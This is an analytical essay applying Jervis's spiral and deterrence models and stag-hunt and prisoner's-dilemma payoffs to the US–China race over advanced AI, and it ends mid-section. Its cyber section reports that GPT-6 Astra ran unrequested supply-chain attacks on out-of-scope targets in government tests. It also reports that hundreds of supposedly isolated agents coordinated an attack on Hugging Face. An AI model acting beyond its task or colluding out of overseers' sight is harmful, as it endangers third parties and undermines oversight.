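# Spiral and deterrence models of the US–China AI rivalry

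## The two models and the rivalry they are applied to

The spiral model and the deterrence model are two explanations in international relations of how rival states end up in conflicts that at least one of them wanted to avoid. The American political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted them in 1976, in the third chapter of his book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In the spiral model, threats make a state that mainly wants safety more hostile, out of fear or anger. In the deterrence model, an ambitious state that receives concessions concludes that it can take more. The models imply roughly opposite policies, so anyone choosing a policy for the competition between the United States and China over advanced artificial intelligence has to judge which model, if either, describes it.

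### The security dilemma

The spiral model rests on an older idea, the security dilemma, which the German-born political scientist John Herz named in 1950. Herz started from groups that live side by side with no higher authority to protect them. Each has reason to fear attack or domination, so each gathers power to be safe. That makes the others less safe, so they prepare for the worst, and the cycle repeats even if no group wants conquest.

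Goodwill alone does not stop the spiral. Jervis (2001) explains in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that even a government certain that its neighbour is peaceful now has to allow for a change of mind later, and that it cannot credibly guarantee its own future conduct either. The forces it buys for protection can usually also be used to attack. In a passage of the 1976 book quoted by NonZero Newsletter, Jervis wrote that states trying to defend themselves get "too much and too little", too much because they gain the ability to attack, and too little because their neighbours arm in reply.

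*The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article on Jervis's work, treats the dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. Stephen Van Evera prefers to separate the two in *Three Types of Spirals*, his MIT teaching notes. He calls it a tragedy when a government knows that its measures threaten others and expects a hostile reply, but goes ahead because it sees no other way to be safe. He calls it a blunder when a government wrongly expects threats to produce obedience, or fails to see which of the other side's interests it is hurting. He reserves the name "spiral model" for blunders. The distinction matters in practice because understanding the rival better can correct a blunder but may do very little to resolve a tragedy.

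### How a spiral runs

A spiral begins when one state threatens or punishes another, expecting it to behave better. The target, which mainly wants safety, takes the pressure as evidence of aggressive aims and responds by arming, widening its own aims, or becoming readier to use force. The first state then concludes that its pressure was too mild and applies more. Two governments with only small differences can end up at war this way.

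The usual illustration is the naval race before the First World War. According to Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024), Germany built up its fleet to dissuade Britain from acting against German interests. Britain responded by building more ships and seeking closer ties with France, so the buildup increased the opposition it was meant to discourage. Van Evera finds both kinds of blunder in Kaiser Wilhelm II. The Kaiser believed that other states give way to threats, when more often they band together against the state making them. He also failed to grasp that Britain considered it vital to keep any single power from dominating the European continent.

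### How concessions go wrong

In the deterrence model, one state begins by making a concession, expecting it to satisfy the other. The other state, which wants to expand, believes that its threats won the concession, so it makes new demands, backed by new threats. Eventually the first state warns that it will fight, but by then the expansionist state largely discounts the warning. It then makes another move that leads to war.

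Munich is the standard case. In September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, agreed to let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, believing this would meet his demands. Hitler took the agreement as a sign that Britain would not fight for its friends. The case also shows the last step of the sequence. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, notes that in the summer of 1939 Hitler still doubted whether Britain would go to war.

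Jervis himself says that the two models only approximate the wars that inspired them. He argues that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought him earlier and on better terms, but they would still have had to fight, because neither side would make the concessions that peace required. In 1914, the great powers may have judged one another's intentions fairly well. British officials disagreed at the time about what Germany wanted, and Jervis does not think historians can yet say whether the view that guided British policy was right.

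Charles Glaser (1992) argues in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* that evidence that Germany wanted to expand, or even that it provoked the war on purpose, does not refute the spiral model. A critic would also have to show that something other than insecurity made Germany want war. Jeffrey Record, writing for the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, warns that the failure of appeasement at Munich is obvious only in hindsight and that Hitler remains unequaled as a threat. Anyone who argues that today's rival is another Hitler therefore has a heavy burden of proof.

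### Opposite mistakes

Van Evera compares the models in another set of course notes, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. He describes both as explaining war by a government's false belief that its policy will make the other side more cooperative. That policy is punishment in the spiral model and appeasement in the deterrence model. The deterrence model also includes a second error, in which the appeased state wrongly dismisses later threats.

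He then asks when "sticks" (threats of punishment) and "carrots" (rewards and concessions) work, and arrives at four possible situations:

- Either sticks or carrots will improve the other side's behaviour.
- Neither will, and both make it worse.
- Carrots will work and sticks will backfire.
- Sticks will work and carrots will backfire.

The choice between the models decides whether a policy succeeds only in the last two situations, but people tend to debate as though those were the only two. The second situation is particularly important because a government can see pressure fail and wrongly conclude that conciliation would have worked.

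In explaining which situation a rival is in, Van Evera gives most weight to whether it is an aggressor, meaning a state whose real aims go well beyond its declared ones, and whether it knows that about itself. A self-aware aggressor will read any concession as weakness. But some aggressors forget each grab as soon as they have made it and sincerely feel wronged when others resist. Van Evera has Wilhelm's Germany in mind, and he thinks appeasement may be safer with such a state.

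The legitimacy of a claim also matters. Conceding to an illegitimate claim sets a wider precedent than conceding to a fair one, but a state that believes in its own illegitimate claim may see firmness as an injustice. Strength matters too, because a strong state is more likely to think that its threats won the concession. The last condition is what is at stake. Some resources are cumulative, meaning that a state that gains them can take things it could not take before, and its aims may then grow.

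### Why fear looks like malice

Spirals are hard to stop because a state's fear is hard for others to recognise. A government with peaceful aims tends to assume that everyone can see they are peaceful. Jervis's example is Korea in 1950. As American troops advanced towards the Yalu, the river on China's border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States did not threaten them. When China did intervene, American leaders still assumed that it had had no cause for alarm, so they concluded that it must be deeply hostile.

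Van Evera analyses the error using attribution theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people explain behaviour. A government underrates how aggressive its own conduct is, and it blames whatever aggression it does notice on circumstances, above all on the other side. It then assumes that the other side knows all this, so it takes an angry reply as bad faith, a bluff by a state that knows it is in the wrong and will back down if challenged. Schoolbooks make the error worse, because children who learn a flattering national history grow up unaware of the injuries their country did to others and think foreign grievances are invented.

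Richard Perle, later an American assistant secretary of defence, described how Senator Henry Jackson, for whom he then worked, applied this thinking to policy. Jackson believed that if the United States was in doubt about Soviet intentions, it should build up its arms, because if the Soviet Union turned out to be peaceful, the only loss would be money. This reasoning omits the possibility at the centre of the spiral model, that the build-up itself changes what a peaceful rival believes and does.

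Friendly acts often do little to correct an image of hostility, because invasions and new weapons draw attention while restraint often produces no event to notice. Jervis observes that the Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War made little impression in the West, and that John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, saw a threatening motive in Soviet arms cuts during the 1950s. On balance, Jervis thinks that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. One exception is Britain in the 1930s, which applied the spiral model to Hitler. The British believed that fear of encirclement lay behind much German hostility, partly because of lessons they had drawn from the First World War.

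Mutual escalation does not prove that the spiral model applies either. Tension between the United States and Japan rose step by step through the 1930s, as it would in a spiral, up to the American oil embargo of 1941 and the attack on Pearl Harbor. But Jervis argues that the exchange of threats mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. Japan would rather risk defeat than give up dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than accept that dominance. He concludes that supporters of the two models disagree less about theory than about what a particular state wants. A state's conduct seldom shows what it wants, because hope of gain and fear of loss can produce the same hostile act.

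### What the deterrence model assumes

The name "deterrence model" causes a good deal of confusion. Jervis called it "deterrence theory" in 1976, and readers often take it for the whole theory of how threats prevent attacks. Glaser shows that it is much narrower. It rests on five assumptions about which deterrence theory in general says little:

1. The adversary is highly expansionist.
2. The two states have few interests in common.
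3. The adversary understands that the state opposing it has no wish to expand.
4. The adversary interprets concessions as weakness.
5. Credibility is tightly connected across issues, so that giving way in one dispute damages a state's reputation in all the others.

A person can reject every one of these assumptions about China, or about the United States, and still think that the country needs to be deterred. Glaser points out that a state that does not value expansion for its own sake may still start a war if it thinks its safety depends on doing so. The third assumption, which Acheson made about the advance to the Yalu, deserves particular suspicion. Where it is wrong, a threat meant to warn an aggressor may reach a government that believes it is the one under attack.

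Glaser then sorts adversaries by whether they are greedy and whether they feel secure. He calls a state greedy if it wants to expand for reasons other than safety. A state that is not greedy is security-seeking, meaning it wants to expand only where it thinks its safety requires it. Jervis's two models cover two of the four resulting combinations.

| | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
| **Greedy** | The adversary in the deterrence model | Left out of both models |
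| **Not greedy** | Left out of both models | The adversary in the spiral model |

The secure state that is not greedy poses little problem for others. Glaser regards the insecure greedy state as the most important omission. It wants more than safety and is also afraid, so a policy for dealing with it has to consider that pressure may increase its fear and concessions may encourage its ambition. The two traits can have a common origin. A government may justify its ambitions as self-defence and come to believe the justification, or it may provoke a coalition against itself, fail to see its own part in that, and take the coalition as proof that it is surrounded. Both traits also vary by degree, so the grid's four categories are only approximate.

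Both models can also fail in the "deep" security dilemma that Jervis's Cold War article describes, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety but cannot get safety on those terms. The obstacle may be technology, fear that the other side is gaining too fast, or a government's own idea of how much security it needs. Although neither state is greedy, reassurance that would end an ordinary spiral fails here.

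### The rivalry over advanced AI

The competition between the United States and China centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. Companies build them, which makes theories about states harder to apply. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Meta and xAI also build frontier models. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Xiaomi. Many of the Chinese firms release their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. Governments influence the competition through funding, regulation, military purchases and trade restrictions.

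The United States leads on public tests, but China is close enough to count as a serious rival. Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks into one index, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in September 2026, on its page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. The same month, Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 on that index for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. The gap of about 12 points is real, but it doesn't translate directly into months of lead, because benchmarks measure only some abilities, the Chinese comparison covers open-weight models, and neither country's companies publish everything they have.

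Chips matter because training a frontier model and running it for many users takes enormous numbers of specialised processors. Ideas and software cross borders easily, but advanced chips come from a short supply chain, in which the American company Nvidia is the leading designer and Taiwan is the main place they are made. A government can therefore try to cut a rival off from them, as Washington has done through export controls. The split already shows in Nvidia's forecast of $108 billion of revenue for a single quarter, which assumes no data-centre sales in China (HotHardware, *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*, August 2026). Chips are also a cumulative resource in Van Evera's sense, because whoever has them can use them to build further capabilities.

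Some people expect the competition to end in a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. They argue that once AI systems can do AI research, the leading country would use them to build better systems sooner. Those systems would speed up the next round, and a lead of months could widen until the other side could not catch up. The leader would then have to turn that lead into military, cyber or economic power before its rival could respond, which is at least as uncertain as the widening of the lead.

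Parts of the first step have begun. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings and humans still supervise the work. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. Other forecasters expect much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for AGI, AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. That date uses a demanding definition and assumes that AGI arrives this century.

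The expectation that a small lead could become permanent affects policy well before anyone knows whether it is true. A security-seeking government that holds it has reason to fear second place, even if it wants only to be left alone by its rival. It will buy chips, fund laboratories and try to slow the other side down, as a greedy government would. If both governments hold the belief strongly enough, assurances of peaceful intent may not reassure either, and the rivalry moves towards Jervis's deep security dilemma.

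## Setting out what each side gains and loses by racing

A government that races for AI out of fear and one that races out of ambition may buy the same chips, but they rank the possible outcomes differently. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, sets out such rankings as simple games. Each of two states either cooperates (C) or defects (D). In the AI rivalry, cooperating means holding back from the most dangerous development, and defecting means racing ahead with it. Writing a state's own choice first gives four outcomes:

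- CC: both restrain.
- DC: it races alone.
- DD: both race.
- CD: it restrains alone.

### Two rankings

The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag and eat well if everyone stays at his post. If one man runs off after a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others lose the stag. Everyone's first choice is to cooperate, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others will chase the rabbit, because he may get nothing if he stays. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

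| | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Best** | CC | DC |
| **Second** | DC | CC |
| **Third** | DD | DD |
| **Worst** | CD | CD |

The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in how each side orders its top two outcomes. In a stag hunt, a state races because it fears that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, it also wants to exploit the other's restraint, and if the two sides play only once, defecting is the only rational choice. Jervis adds that repeating the prisoner's dilemma endlessly makes it more like a stag hunt, since each side would then give up its ability to defect if the other did the same.

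Governments do not always consider all four outcomes. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and favoured a British railway. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, and this omission strongly biased the analysis. The same possibility is missing from the argument that if America does not build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), China will.

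### Why restraining alone matters most

Jervis thinks the fear of CD (cooperating while the other side defects) drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today will probably take the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A well-fed hunter can wait to see what the others do, and so can a state that could survive being cheated. Such a state doesn't have to arm at the first ambiguous sign of danger, and its calm makes it less frightening to its neighbours.

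His example is the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as "the super". Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Advocates answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The two camps could have agreed about Soviet intentions and still disagreed about the bomb, because they put different values on CD. People who expect AI to give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage see CD as disastrous, as the advocates did.

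In Jervis's view, the best arrangement is one where a state would lose little if the other cheated but lose a lot if cooperation collapsed altogether.

### How much trust restraint needs

Some illustrative numbers show how the fear of CD works. Suppose a state values the outcomes like this:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 1 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

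This is a stag hunt. If *p* is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). The two are equal at *p* = 0.5, so restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to restrain.

If restraining alone is worth −5 instead of 1, restraint makes sense only if the rival is at least 87.5 per cent likely to restrain, even though joint restraint is still both sides' first choice and neither has become greedier. Two governments that would both rather stop could easily have less confidence in each other than that.

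If the value of racing alone rises to 5 and CD returns to 1, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth one point more than restraint whatever the rival does, so each side does better by racing even if it fully trusts the other to hold back.

In an AI race, unlike an ordinary arms race, a developer may lose control of the system it builds, and a sufficiently powerful system could then harm both countries. Let *q* be the chance that a race, by one side or both, ends this way, and let that outcome be worth −10 to each. Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 5 − 15*q*. Joint restraint is still worth 4, so once *q* exceeds 1/15, or about 6.7 per cent, a state does better to restrain itself if its rival does, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

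| Chance of losing control | Racing alone | Both racing | Restraining alone | Trust needed | Trust needed if CD starts at −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | Restraint never pays | Restraint never pays |
| 10% | 3.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 64% | 93% |
| 20% | 2 | −0.4 | −1.2 | 29% | 74% |

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, uses a similar model to argue that an agreement not to build superintelligence is feasible. Its turning point is again what a state gains by racing alone instead of joining in restraint, divided by the difference in payoff between winning and catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes at a 10 per cent risk. The post correctly notes that this figure does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race. This is only partly reassuring, because a worse CD leaves the game a stag hunt but raises the trust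 needed at a 10 per cent risk from 64 to 93 per cent, as the last column of the table shows.

This highly simplified example treats each government as a single player that chooses once, between two options, without seeing the other's choice. It assumes that the two are equally strong and hold the same beliefs, and that a race by one side is as dangerous as a race by both. Because the values are illustrative, the percentages show how the trust needed changes with risk and are not estimates of how much Washington or Beijing would need.

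### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out which type of game the race is rather than assuming it. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives *A* and the other receives *B*, which is positive because a latecomer can still adopt the technology. Countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to develop AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and instability between great powers.

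A country that accelerates alone has a better chance of coming first, which gives it an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(A − B). If that gain is larger than the shared cost, *c*, the result is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, the result is a coordination game, in which joint restraint and joint acceleration are both stable and both countries prefer joint restraint. For example, if A = 100, B = 20 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16, so a cost of 10 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 20 gives a coordination game. In the coordination game, the trust a country needs in order to hold back is the gain divided by the cost, which is 80 per cent when *c* is 20 and 40 per cent when *c* is 40.

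Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, earning returns from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. The threat of permanent acceleration after any defection can then sustain joint restraint, provided AGI is unlikely in any one round and restraint yields higher returns in the meantime than joint acceleration. Both conditions are doubtful for AI. A government that expects AGI within a couple of years has few future rounds in which to benefit from restraint, and faster development may bring in revenue sooner.

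Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions that people use to justify a race. The first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. The paper then argues that these assumptions make racing dangerous in three ways:

- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it succeeds.
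- A system that can defeat great powers can also destroy the state that built it, and the sudden jump in ability that such an advantage requires leaves little time to develop controls.
- Even a controlled system would give a few people enormous power inside the winning country, which threatens the democracy that an American project would claim to defend.

A state that accepts all this would rather not build superintelligence if it trusted its rival not to build it either. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They argue that the better joint restraint is than joint racing, the less trust each state needs to hold back, so an agreement could work even with imperfect verification.

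Their two examples imply that each side needs very different amounts of trust in the other before it restrains itself. Their payoff table gives 10 for joint restraint, 1 for joint racing, and 2 and 0 for the mixed outcomes. As printed, the table gives the 2 to the side that restrains alone, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did and contradicts the text. With those two entries switched, restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to restrain. In the other example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back, and considers that outcome equally bad, so it goes ahead. To stop, it would need to be 90 per cent confident that China would not build it. This example counts only one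 of the three dangers. Adding the risks of war and of concentrated power would lower the confidence required, but nobody has measured by how much.

Despite their titles, the two works are compatible. The RAND model contains both games and leaves the size of *c* open, while Katzke and Futerman argue that *c* must be large if the prize is large. The main question is whether the danger grows as fast as the reward. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two are independent and suggest relaxing this assumption in later work. If danger and reward rise together, a bigger prize gives a side no new reason to race against a rival that holds back.

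Restraint also means different things in these works. In the RAND model, AGI still arrives, but by a safer route, whereas in *The Manhattan Trap* nobody builds superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* also assumes that states seek security, so its result cannot show how a greedy state would behave. Such a state would value DC (racing while the rival holds back) more highly and might still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

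### When a shared danger fails to restrain

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker result. In this model, each side fears that the other will deploy first. A catastrophe would hurt both sides whoever deployed, so its harm cancels out when each compares deploying with letting the other go first. The worse the catastrophe, the wider the range of conditions in which rational actors deploy even though deployment does more harm than good. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Washington and Beijing as both knowing that the technology is unsafe, but each fearing even more that the other will get it first.

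The worked example shows the same effect. Once the rival is racing, a state runs the risk *q* whether or not it joins in, so the danger gives it almost no reason to hold back. A shared danger encourages restraint only when a government thinks its restraint could help avert the danger. Tan's result is therefore a good guide to a race that both sides believe nobody can stop, but it doesn't show that they are right.

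*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which one side can reduce the danger alone. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible that would end both firms' profits. At low risk, the only equilibrium, meaning a pattern from which neither firm gains by departing, is for both to race. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing (slowing down to let safety catch up) are both equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is an equilibrium. Joint racing is always an equilibrium in a stag hunt, but not in this model, because the danger depends on the leading firm, which can lower it by pausing alone. Pacing becomes harder when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment. The model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think it might also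 apply to the United States and China.

The worked example is just as sensitive to this assumption. If the chance of losing control stays at 10 per cent when one side races but rises to 30 per cent when both do, joint racing is worth −1.6, less than the −0.1 from restraining alone. Each side then does better by restraining, whatever the rival does. But if CD, the payoff from restraining alone, starts at −5, the game is a stag hunt again.

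The assumption that both sides are equally strong is also doubtful. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one state leads and racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Depending on the size of the lead and how bad the states think losing control would be, both may pause, both may race, or the outcome may depend on trust. In another case, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. American critics of a unilateral pause fear this outcome, with China as the laggard, and greater trust would not prevent it.

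### When governments misread each other

So far each state has been unsure what its rival will do. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2023) separates three sources of that doubt. Mistrust is uncertainty about the rival's preferences or capabilities. Misperception is a mistaken or unclear view of what the rival did. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the rival has seen and how much it trusts the state. The paper's example is a 2022 security conference at which the American defence secretary and the Chinese defence minister each insisted that his side's position on Taiwan had not changed and blamed others for upsetting the status quo.

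Players in their spiral game are either normal, with stag-hunt preferences, or bad, meaning they always take the hawkish action. Peace is possible only if each side thinks the other is sufficiently unlikely to be bad. With the first set of payoffs above, the limit is a 50 per cent chance of a bad rival, and with CD at −5 it is 12.5 per cent. These limits are the earlier trust thresholds subtracted from 100 per cent, but in this game trust must also be mutual. If Washington trusts Beijing completely but knows that Beijing does not trust it, Washington will race too, because it expects Beijing to race.

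Moving in turn can help. Suppose one side restrains first and the other copies whatever it sees, but misreads restraint as racing one time in ten. With the first set of payoffs, the first mover gains by restraining if the chance of a bad rival is below about 63 per cent. With CD at −5, that limit drops to about 14 per cent, and to below 3 per cent if the other side misreads restraint one time in five. So a visible first step is much less useful to a government that thinks one misreading could ruin it.

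Over repeated rounds, normal players eventually settle into peace if both sides can see when a misreading has happened. If they cannot, one early misreading can trap them in permanent conflict. The player whose restraint went unrecognised sees a hostile reply, doesn't know what caused it, and concludes that the rival is probably bad. This happens when misreadings are rare, because an apparently hostile act is then strong evidence of hostility. When players remember only recent events, they alternate between conflict and peace.

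Acemoglu and Wolitzky also analyse a deterrence game, which is closer to deterrence theory in general than to Jervis's deterrence model. The attacker prefers to attack whatever the defender does, and the defender wants to match the attacker's choice. If the defender sees perfectly, the attacker holds back because it knows the defender would match an attack. If the defender sometimes mistakes peace for attack, it can't retaliate against every apparent attack without often punishing an innocent rival, so the attacker sometimes attacks. If the defender has the first set of payoffs above and misreads peace one time in ten, the attacker attacks about 9 per cent of the time. Doubling the misreadings raises this to about 17 per cent and makes retaliation more frequent. In these simple versions, seeing the rival's conduct more clearly helps against an ambitious state as well as a frightened one.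 However, when the defender can receive several kinds of signal, more precise information does not always reduce attacks.

### Leaders who doubt the risk

Leaders act on their own estimates of *q*. An analyst who thinks a race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in loss of control may therefore model two governments as playing a stag hunt when they are really in a prisoner's dilemma. This objection is largely right about prediction. Jervis similarly says that decision makers respond to how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the risks alike, and they list differing perceptions as one of their model's limitations.

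A single sceptical leader is enough to make both sides race. Suppose one leader puts *q* at 20 per cent and the other, the sceptic, puts it at 2 per cent. For the sceptic, racing alone is worth 4.7 and joint restraint only 4, so racing is always better. The worried leader knows this and races too, because restraining alone is worth −1.2 and racing −0.4. Acemoglu and Wolitzky would class the sceptic as a bad player, though he may have no ambition to dominate anyone. Evidence about the technology might change his mind, but reassurance about American or Chinese intentions would not.

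A leader who expects large benefits may even prefer joint racing to joint restraint, a ranking that game theorists call Deadlock. The individual rounds in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) have this structure. Over the whole game, two players who always play safe expect 59 points each, and two who always play unsafe each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Joint restraint is therefore better only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 per cent. At lower risks, both players expect more from racing, so diplomacy has no shared loss to prevent.

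There is little evidence about what leaders believe. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* notes that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Elon Musk of xAI have put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. It also cites Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who say the chance is more than zero, and a speech in which Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control. But company heads do not set national policy, and "more than zero" could easily mean less than 1/15. Roussel and colleagues accept that the game depends on how leaders perceive the risk and argue that concern is rising, but they rely heavily on expert statements and opinion polls, which may not match what governments believe.

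The two governments may not place the same value on winning. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), only the US government appears so far to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. Establishing what each government actually wants would require separate evidence.

A leader can also take loss of control very seriously and still race. Suppose a leader trusts the home laboratories and puts the risk at 2 per cent if they race alone, 20 per cent if the rival races alone, and 11 per cent if both race. If the rival restrains itself, racing is then worth 4.7 and restraint 4. If the rival races, racing is worth about 0.7 and restraint −1.2. Alarm about the rival's carelessness thus strengthens the case for racing. Both leaders can think this way at once, and further warnings will do little to slow them unless each comes to believe that their own country's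 laboratories could lose control as well.

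## Judging whether AI favours attack or defence

How much a government risks by holding back depends partly on what its rival could do with a lead. Jervis asks whether the weapons of a given period favour offence or defence, and whether a rival can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Offence has the advantage when a state can destroy its rival's army and take territory more easily than it can protect its own. The answers to the two questions combine into four possible worlds.

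### Jervis's four worlds

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals cannot tell them apart** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but both sides may be able to feel safe |
| **Rivals can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed | Doubly stable |

In Jervis's "doubly dangerous" world, a state that only wants safety buys the same weapons as an aggressor and has good reason to use them first. Arms races are likely, and crises turn into wars because each side fears being attacked first. Jervis finds no perfect example, though Europe before 1914 comes close.

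Where defence has the advantage but looks like offence, states still alarm each other, though they have time to react and can show restraint. Jervis thinks most periods of history have been like this. Where offence has the advantage but is easy to tell from defence, a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful by not buying offensive weapons, and it gets some warning when a neighbour starts to buy them. An attack may still succeed, and if offence is strong enough, even a peaceful state may strike first. In the doubly stable world, where defence has the advantage and is easy to tell from offence, no state needs to attack to be safe, and aggressors reveal themselves by the weapons they buy.

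The advantage of attack or defence has two parts. The first is the cost of offsetting a rival's spending, which determines how arms races develop. Suppose a rival adds $10 billion of forces and each dollar takes 50 cents to offset. The state adds $5 billion, the rival answers with $2.5 billion, and the additions shrink until the two sides have spent about $20 billion between them. If each dollar takes two dollars to offset, the additions go from $10 billion to $20 billion to $40 billion and keep growing. The second part is whether a state does better by striking first with the forces it already has, which matters most in a crisis.

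Leaders can be wrong about both parts. In 1914 most of them expected the attacker to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if they had known this, each army would have rushed to its own trenches, which would have threatened nobody. On his reading, Europe's leaders behaved as if they lived in the doubly dangerous world when the technology of the time suited the doubly stable one.

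In a more recent model, a bigger offensive advantage is not always worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much stronger. A moderate offensive advantage is worst for them, because they pay for large forces to deter attack and still fight large wars when deterrence fails. When offence is very strong, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper, though that is little reassurance if the war involves nuclear weapons.

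### Cyber operations

Much of the recent evidence on AI in cyber conflict concerns attack. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported on its tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The tests took place in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters meant to catch dangerous uses) switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the task. The figure for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

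OpenAI's risk ratings have risen quickly too. In February 2026, OpenAI took the precaution of treating GPT-5.3-Codex as a "High" cyber risk, the first model it had rated that way at launch. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it placed Astra at the "Critical" level.

AI agents have also broken into real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

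These results show that AI can attack and is getting better at it, but not that it favours attack. Such tests measure what an attacker achieves against particular targets, whereas the balance also depends on what defenders achieve with the same models and what each side has to spend. A system that finds a flaw for an intruder can also find it for the software's owner. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon expects a leap in cyber offence to bring a leap in defence, with an unclear net effect if both sides have the technology. A better test would give attackers and defenders the same models and budgets, then record how often the attackers got in.

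In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and considered how AI might change each. Attackers choose whom to strike and when, and need only one success. Defenders choose how to build their networks, can watch what happens on them, and can recover from damage. Lohn finds that AI will help each side in some ways and hinder it in others, so there is no single answer, and calls these assessments preliminary. Costs are especially uncertain. Lohn mentions earlier work in which cost estimates for offensive operations differed by a factor of about a million.

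### When both sides invest more

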